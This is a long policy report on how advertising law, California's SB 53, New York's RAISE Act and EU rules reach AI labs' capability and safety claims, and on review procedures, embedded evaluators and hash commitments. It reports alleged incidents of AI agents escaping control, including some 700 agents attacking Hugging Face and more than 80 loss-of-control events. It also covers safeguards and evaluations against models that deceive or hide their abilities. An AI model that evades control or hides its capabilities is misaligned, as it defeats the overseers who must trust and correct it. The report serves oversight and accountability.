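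In August 2025 the FTC gave final approval to an order that bars Workado from advertising the accuracy of its detection products without competent and reliable evidence. Workado must also keep that evidence, tell customers about the settlement and send the FTC compliance reports. Workado paid no fine, but each later breach of the order could cost it more than $50,000.

Lawyers don't yet know what will count as competent and reliable evidence for an AI product. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) predicts that companies will need information about how they trained and tested the model. For a benchmark score, that would probably include the model version and the number of attempts.

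Microsoft advertised that up to 75 percent of users said its Copilot assistant made them more productive. In June 2025 the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for the advertising industry, recommended that Microsoft change or drop the claim, because a survey of how productive people feel doesn't measure how much work they do. Neither the division nor the FTC appears to have ruled on a frontier lab's benchmark score.

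Advertising law could apply to many posts by lab staff. If an engineer writes that a model the lab sells makes no mistakes in tax returns, the FTC may treat the post as an endorsement and hold the lab responsible. A claim about an unreleased model is harder to call advertising, since nobody can buy the model. OpenAI could argue that its announcement of an Olympiad gold medal didn't advertise a product, although the news probably made ChatGPT more attractive.

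Regulators have little reason to object when a company understates what its product can do, because the company mostly just loses sales, but they do care about hidden dangers. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety, partly under a state law against deceptive trade practices. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation and also named Altman, the chief executive, as a defendant.

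### What SB 53 forbids

California's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, defined as those who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law forbids them to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead people about whether they do.

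A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve at least one of these:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
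- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

A lab could therefore break the law by falsely saying that its model can't help anyone make a nerve agent, but not by falsely saying that the model had solved ten Erdős problems.

SB 53 exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". An executive who sincerely believes that a model is harmless, but never asked the people who tested it, meets the first condition but may well fail the second. SB 53 therefore demands more care than investor lawsuits over the same statement, which would usually require proof that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless. A lab's best defense would be a record showing that someone had checked the statement against the test results.

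Under SB 53, only the state attorney general can sue for penalties. These run up to $1 million per violation and apply only to the larger developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under it. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, late amendments added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. The fine alone would do little to deter a company as rich as Anthropic.

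SB 53 is unusual because a lab can violate it by understating a model's capabilities. Its wording also covers exaggerated danger, so a lab that made up a bioweapons risk for publicity could violate it.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53 in February 2026, after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework required special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

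OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in this model. But OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests, which is a common weakness in claims that a model is below a threshold.

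Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and found them unambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. OpenAI could have done this easily, since SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Instead, it explained its interpretation in the model's system card.

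The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and California has announced no penalty under SB 53. If the case reached court, the ambiguous wording of its framework might help OpenAI, because a company can more easily defend its reading as reasonable when the text supports several. Other labs could conclude that a vague framework is legally safer than a precise one.

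### Two lawsuits in November 2026

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its models' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents, AI programs that act with little human direction, took part in the intrusion, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but that in the weeks before the attack it missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped.

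Bonta also alleges that OpenAI was not open about how often this happened. The company told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If OpenAI presented the 27 as a complete list, it understated the problem by a factor of about three. The gap would be easier to defend if OpenAI had offered the 27 as examples or used a narrower definition of an incident.

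OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Neither point explains the difference between the two counts.

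Bonta cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, on the first page of his complaint. The older laws may fit better. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, which is far below SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI could argue that its assurances about test environments weren't about catastrophic risk. Unfair competition law has no such threshold. Its penalty is only $2,500 per violation, but a court can count many violations, order the company to change its practices and make it give up profits. The state can also use that law to pursue breaches of other statutes, possibly including SB 53.

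Four days earlier, four nonprofits had asked the same court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new models. They also sued under unfair competition law, since private groups can't seek penalties under SB 53. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the companies' own warnings as evidence, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophe might be too costly to insure. The companies did not immediately respond, according to the Associated Press' *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026).

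A company lawyer who read both complaints might conclude that reassuring the public and warning it are equally risky, and advise staff to do neither. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* similarly argued that SB 53's ban on misleading statements gives labs a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk in interviews and posts.

SB 53 partly addresses this by making some disclosures compulsory. When a large developer releases a new model, its system card must summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, even if the developer avoids the subject elsewhere, such as on a podcast. It may redact trade secrets or hazardous details, but it generally has to describe and justify the redactions and keep the original for five years. For models it uses only internally, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential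 summary, normally every three months.

Someone still has to check these documents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for providing no systematic way to verify compliance. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, is more positive about the law's design but also recommends that California improve its capacity to evaluate models. The state's first annual report on safety incidents, due by January 1, 2027, will contain only anonymised totals, so readers won't learn which lab had which incident.

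### New York, Europe and Washington

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version, which is closer to SB 53, on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write detailed rules. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their safety frameworks, with the same exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) sets the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

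The European Union relies more on private reports to a regulator. Its code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Normally before putting one of its most powerful models on the market, a signatory must send the European Commission's AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. It must also report serious incidents, within two days if a model has badly disrupted critical infrastructure and within five days after a serious cybersecurity breach.

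The Commission has had the power to fine model providers since August 2, 2026. A company that gives it incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request may have to pay up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. That could far exceed California's $1 million. But this fine covers what a lab tells the regulator, so an executive wouldn't incur it by misleading a podcast audience.

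On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, and by mid-November 2026 Congress had not passed a national standard to replace the state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar state bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts.

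### Which false statements the laws reach

The table shows how American advertising law and SB 53 would apply to some statements a large lab or its staff might make, assuming each is false.

| False statement | Advertising law | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales page: "Our model is 98% accurate on tax questions" | Yes | No |
| Press call: "Our unreleased model proved a famous theorem" | Probably not | No |
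| System card: "The model can't help anyone build a biological weapon" | Possibly, if it would matter to customers | Yes |
| Launch post: "We followed our safety framework" | Possibly | Yes |
| Researcher's own account: "Our internal model is no better at hacking than the public one" | Probably not | Unclear |

SB 53 might not cover the researcher's post, because the ban applies to statements by the developer, which is normally a company. A chief executive's interview would probably count as the company's statement, but a researcher's post marked as a personal view might not, and no court appears to have decided the question. The post also compares two models without mentioning any catastrophe, so the attorney general would have to show that it misled people about a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A security team that relied on the post and delayed its repairs would probably have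 no claim under either law.

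## Review procedures compared on one claim

A researcher's post about an unreleased model's hacking ability may fall outside both advertising law and SB 53, so the lab's own review procedure may be the only check on it. Suppose a researcher drafts this post: "Our unreleased model now does a week of expert security work on its own."

A checker would need separate evidence for almost every phrase. The table's last column describes an invented test that the researcher might have based the draft on.

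| Phrase | What a checker needs to know | What the invented test found |
|---|---|---|
| "unreleased model" | Which version, and with which safeguards | Last week's checkpoint, with safeguards off |
| "does" | The number of attempts and failures | 14 successes in 40 attempts, four at each of ten tasks |
| "a week" | Whose week, and whether anyone timed it | Staff guessed 40 hours per task and timed an expert on one |
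| "expert security work" | Which kinds of task | Finding and exploiting flaws, with nothing on defending a network |
| "on its own" | Any human help | An engineer got the model unstuck in two of the successful attempts |

The model completed seven tasks at least once. On two of them, it succeeded only once, after the engineer rescued the attempt, so it completed five tasks unaided. It succeeded unaided in 12 of 40 attempts, or 30 percent.

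"A week" is the part of the claim with the least support. METR often describes a model by its time horizon, the length of task it completes with a given probability, commonly 50 percent. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take. A model that succeeds at week-long tasks 30 percent of the time has a 50 percent time horizon of less than a week. Measuring how long people take is also expensive, since timing one expert on each of the ten tasks would take about 400 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities METR tracks are getting harder to measure.

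The researcher could instead write something that is still impressive and short enough for a post: "In our test, an unreleased model completed 5 of 10 hacking tasks unaided, with four tries at each. We estimate that each task takes an expert a week."

A review procedure should also handle a claim that is true but unwelcome. Suppose the model had succeeded unaided in 38 of 40 attempts, the experts' times were reliable, and managers wanted to withhold the result because regulators might ask about safeguards. The next table compares five procedures on both versions of the claim. The times in the table are rough estimates, except those for outside sign-off, which are based on METR's published reviews.

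| Procedure | Who decides | Wait before posting | Errors it catches | Errors it creates | If the claim is true but unwelcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prior review | The author | None | Those the author notices | False claims and dangerous details get out | It appears, at the author's own risk |
| Correction afterwards | The author, then whoever handles corrections | None | Those colleagues or readers notice | Many people see only the first version | It appears, but managers may press for a softer "correction" |
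| Second expert's check | The author, after hearing a colleague | An hour to a day | Wrong numbers, missing failures, human help | Both people may share a blind spot | It appears, unless the colleague talks the author out of it |
| Tiered approval | The author, except on listed secrets and hazards | None to two working days | The same, plus dangerous details | Authors may put a post in the wrong tier | It appears by the deadline, without the listed details |
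| Outside sign-off | An evaluator, within limits the lab sets | Weeks or months | Mistakes the whole lab shares | The claim is out of date, or appears without its evidence | It depends on the lab's access and redaction terms |

### Posting first

With no review, the draft would probably be published as written. The author knows about the engineer's help but may consider it too minor to mention. Readers can't find out about the help because they have neither the model nor the records. Thomas Bloom could expose OpenAI's false Erdős claim within days because the ten old papers were public. Here, only a colleague could object, and they would have to contradict a teammate in public.

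A corrections procedure makes it easier to correct a post after publication by naming someone who must answer complaints, from inside or outside the lab, within about a day. This is enough for most posts whose claims outsiders can check. It doesn't help with a post that includes a working attack, because people who have copied the attack will still have it after the author deletes the post.

Posting first does protect the unwelcome truth. Nobody can suppress the 38 successes beforehand, although the lab may dismiss the author for disclosing them.

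### A second expert

In about an hour, a colleague with access to the test records could find the 26 failures and see that the engineer had helped. The colleague doesn't need the power to block the post, because most authors will fix an error once someone shows it to them.

The check works less well on assumptions that the whole team shares. If everyone in the office believes the tasks take a week, a second person from the same office will probably accept the figure. Simple errors can also get through. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) records that the evaluators also saw a draft of an internal review of the report. Anthropic had evidently arranged its own check, but the miscount still reached METR.

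METR thought the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse to provide much evidence about risk. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because later evidence, including its own tests, supported that conclusion. A reviewer who had checked only whether the claim was true would have missed the survey's weaknesses.

The author can also tell readers how much checking took place. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much coding agents had increased a researcher's output, given that Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that output had more than doubled if each line was as good and as concise as before. He began the note by saying that its assumptions and conclusion were his own opinion, that others at METR disagreed, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had. Readers therefore know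 to treat the estimate as one person's calculation.

### Tiered approval

Under tiered approval, a lab reserves the heavier checks for high-stakes posts that outsiders can't verify. A post has high stakes if people who believed it might change a safeguard, an investment or a law. The invented post has high stakes and outsiders couldn't test it without the lab's help, so it gets the most review, while a trivial post, such as an office joke, gets none.

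1. The author compares the draft with a short list of subjects that need review, like the one in Elon Musk's revised settlement but covering matters such as new test scores, unreleased models and danger thresholds.
2. Ordinary opinion and comments on published results go out immediately. A forecast labelled as a personal view is opinion, unless it implies something about private test results.
3. For a new result, the author writes an evidence note of no more than a page, and a colleague from another team compares it with the draft and the records.
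4. For a dangerous ability, a hazard reviewer also reads the draft and may remove only items on a written list, such as working attacks.
5. If nobody has objected after one working day, or two when the post needs hazard review, the author may publish. The exception is a detail of an unfixed software flaw, which waits for the fix.
6. If the post turns out to be wrong, the author corrects it from the same account and the lab adds the correction to a public log.

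For the invented post, the evidence note would contain the last column of the first table, the name of the colleague who checked it, and a line on what nobody checked. Some claims need other entries. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that a lab reporting a productivity survey should give the question and how long people spent answering, and should say if it doesn't consider the survey very meaningful. This advice would apply to the informal Slack polls Brinsa describes, in which Anthropic staff voted with emoji and estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

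Suppose the author submits the draft and note on Monday morning. By Tuesday the colleague has asked about the phrase "on its own" and the author has rewritten the sentence. The hazard reviewer finds no attack or named product to remove, and the post can go out on Wednesday morning. In the unwelcome version, a manager may comment during those two days but can't extend them.

The list of secrets is the procedure's weak point. If it includes the existence of unreleased models, the reviewer can remove the whole post, and the author can only appeal.

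Each entry in the correction log should give the original words, the correction, both dates and the reason. The log should also cover understatements, such as an employee's claim that no model can do a task that an internal model had already done. Labs can publish unwelcome information in batches when they choose to. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also starting a new internal process for reporting safety problems.

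No lab or standards body is known to have published this whole procedure. Some parts adapt existing proposals or practices, and the last column marks the author's synthesis.

| Part | Existing basis | Author's synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | None | Using stakes and checkability together |
| Free opinion | The 2024 open letter from lab staff | Exempting all ordinary opinion |
| Evidence note | The STREAM standard and Redwood Research's questions | A one-page form for posts |
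| Hazard review | STREAM's rule on withholding dangerous details | Limiting the reviewer to a written list |
| Deadline | Target times in government review | Treating silence as consent |
| Correction log | OpenAI's history file for its mathematics papers | Covering all capability claims |

### What outside evaluators may publish

No lab is known to ask outsiders to approve staff posts. The closest practice began in autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI started giving independent evaluators access, mainly to assess safety. These access agreements show what an outsider could say if a lab asked one to confirm the invented post.

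Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and a place to work, and that Anthropic may require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move into Anthropic") (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their reports.

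Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's November assessment, and it removed most of the key evidence. In return, METR was allowed to disclose the removals and say whether a finding depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but readers still have to trust its judgement about the evidence it couldn't.

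OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) and will set its own priorities within the agreed access.
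- Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers and publish some of what it learns.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce has only six weeks, starting in early December. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and may request redactions, and Transluce takes no payment. Transluce will say publicly which requests for more access OpenAI granted or refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report.

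OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's September principles for assessors include a chance to fix problems before the assessors publish, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has a section on "responsible disclosure periods". A delay makes more sense for a flaw that attackers could use than for an exaggerated score, which a lab can correct the same day.

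Under Transluce's terms, an outsider could not publicly confirm or deny the invented post, because Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo's terms are less restrictive, but its rule on conversations could still keep it from publishing a relevant fact. If the engineer mentioned over lunch that the model had needed help, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently, say from the test records. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could tell readers so and explain how the lack of confirmation limited the conclusions.

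Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Slack is where an employee would have mentioned that a result took two restarts, so the missing access matters for checking capability claims as well as for safety.

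All of this depends on the lab's consent. Anthropic declined to let the British AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Funding is also a problem, because Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

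Outside review takes too long for ordinary posts. METR published its review of the February risk report in May, and its November assessment came after eleven weeks of access. Outside review suits a few important documents, such as a system card or a statement that a model is below a danger threshold.

### Fixing a claim with a hash

Sometimes a lab has a good reason to withhold its evidence for a while, for example because the evidence describes an unfixed security flaw. A hash commitment lets the lab prove later that it had a particular document on a particular day. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, and changing even a comma produces a completely different string. The lab combines its document *m* with a long random number *r* and publishes only the result:

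$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

Here *H* is the hash function and the two bars mean that *r* and *m* are joined end to end. When the lab later publishes *r* and *m*, anyone can recompute *c* in a second and see whether it matches. To cheat, the lab would need two different documents with the same hash. With a good 256-bit function, finding such a pair would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any existing computer could make.

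The random number stops people from guessing the document. If *m* were just "14 successes in 40 attempts", a competitor could hash all 41 possible scores and see which one matched.

Anthropic used this method when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, it published hashes of documents about flaws that software makers had not yet fixed, and promised to release the documents later. After the release, readers could confirm that Anthropic had the evidence in April. They could not use the hashes to answer Heidy Khlaaf's question about false positives, because a lab chooses which documents to hash.

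For the same reason, a lab could hash one forecast of success and one of failure and later reveal whichever came true. It should therefore publish a numbered list of its commitments, with a date for opening each. The invented post's writer could commit to the evidence note and the test records on the day of posting and open them when the model launches. A lab could also commit to a secret test plan before running the test, which would give most of the benefits of registration without revealing dangerous questions.

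### Grading AI results

Reporting standards are meant to prevent vague claims by making everyone answer the same questions. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, a February 2026 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes one for mathematics. Under this standard, each result gets a letter for autonomy and a number for significance. The letter is H if the work was mainly human, C if people and AI collaborated, and A if the AI worked essentially alone. The number runs from 0 (negligible novelty) to 4 (a landmark breakthrough), with 2 meaning publishable research. A publishable result that an AI produced essentially alone is rated A2.

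Separate grades make it harder for excitement about one to affect the other. GPT-5's ten Erdős solutions of October 2025 would have scored 0 for significance, however little help the model needed to find them, because other people had already published them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis clearly deserves a 4, but readers would need to know what Levent Alpöge contributed before choosing between C and A. The DeepMind researchers also propose a "human-AI interaction card" showing the important prompts and answers, which would help settle such questions.

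A lab that grades its own work can still be too generous. DeepMind put none of its own results in the top two levels, but a company selling shares might be more tempted to give itself a 4. Specialists outside the lab should assign the number, and they may need a year or two to see what a result leads to. The letter depends on facts the lab can report immediately.

The autonomy grade would work well for the invented post because it would separate the 12 unaided successes from the two that needed an engineer. Hacking tests rarely aim at new knowledge, so a grade for difficulty would be more useful than the significance grade, with a note on whether the target had active defenders. Transluce plans to report its operating conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so that readers can also compare how much access different evaluators had.

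### Delay, capture, rivals and false assurance

Any review slows people down, but the length of the delay matters. If hacking ability grows at the rate the AI Security Institute estimated in February, the best models improve by about 1 percent during a two-day review and by more than 50 percent during a three-month one. Exempting ordinary opinion from review also limits the demands on colleagues' time. If 1,000 employees each post once a week and one post in 20 contains a new result, spending an hour on each check takes 50 hours a week across the company.

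Communications staff may take over any review procedure, because they care most about the wording and have the most time to argue about it. Under tiered approval, they can comment on a post but can't block it. It would also help if the last person to edit a factual sentence had seen the data. If a press officer shortens "5 of 10 tasks unaided" to "most tasks", the draft should go back to the colleague who read the test records. This check won't stop an ambitious researcher from writing what the company wants to hear.

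A rival that skips review can announce first, and in mathematics a few days can decide who gets the credit. A hash commitment reduces the pressure to rush, since a lab can establish the date of its proof and then take a week to check it. If the 2014 findings on health news apply to AI, careful labs may lose less attention than they fear. A record of their checks would also help them defend themselves under SB 53. These advantages probably won't be enough to keep a company from rushing when it is about to sell shares and a competitor has just announced something spectacular.

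Approval can also make readers too trusting. Suppose 20 of every 100 drafts contain an error and a colleague catches 60 percent of them. Eight wrong posts still go out, now with the lab's approval. A second colleague with the same success rate would cut that number to about three if the two made independent mistakes, but it would stay at eight if both relied on the same faulty answer key. A lab should therefore attach a sentence describing what was done instead of a general "verified" badge. For example, it could write, "A colleague checked the test records, but we have timed a human expert on only one of the ten tasks."
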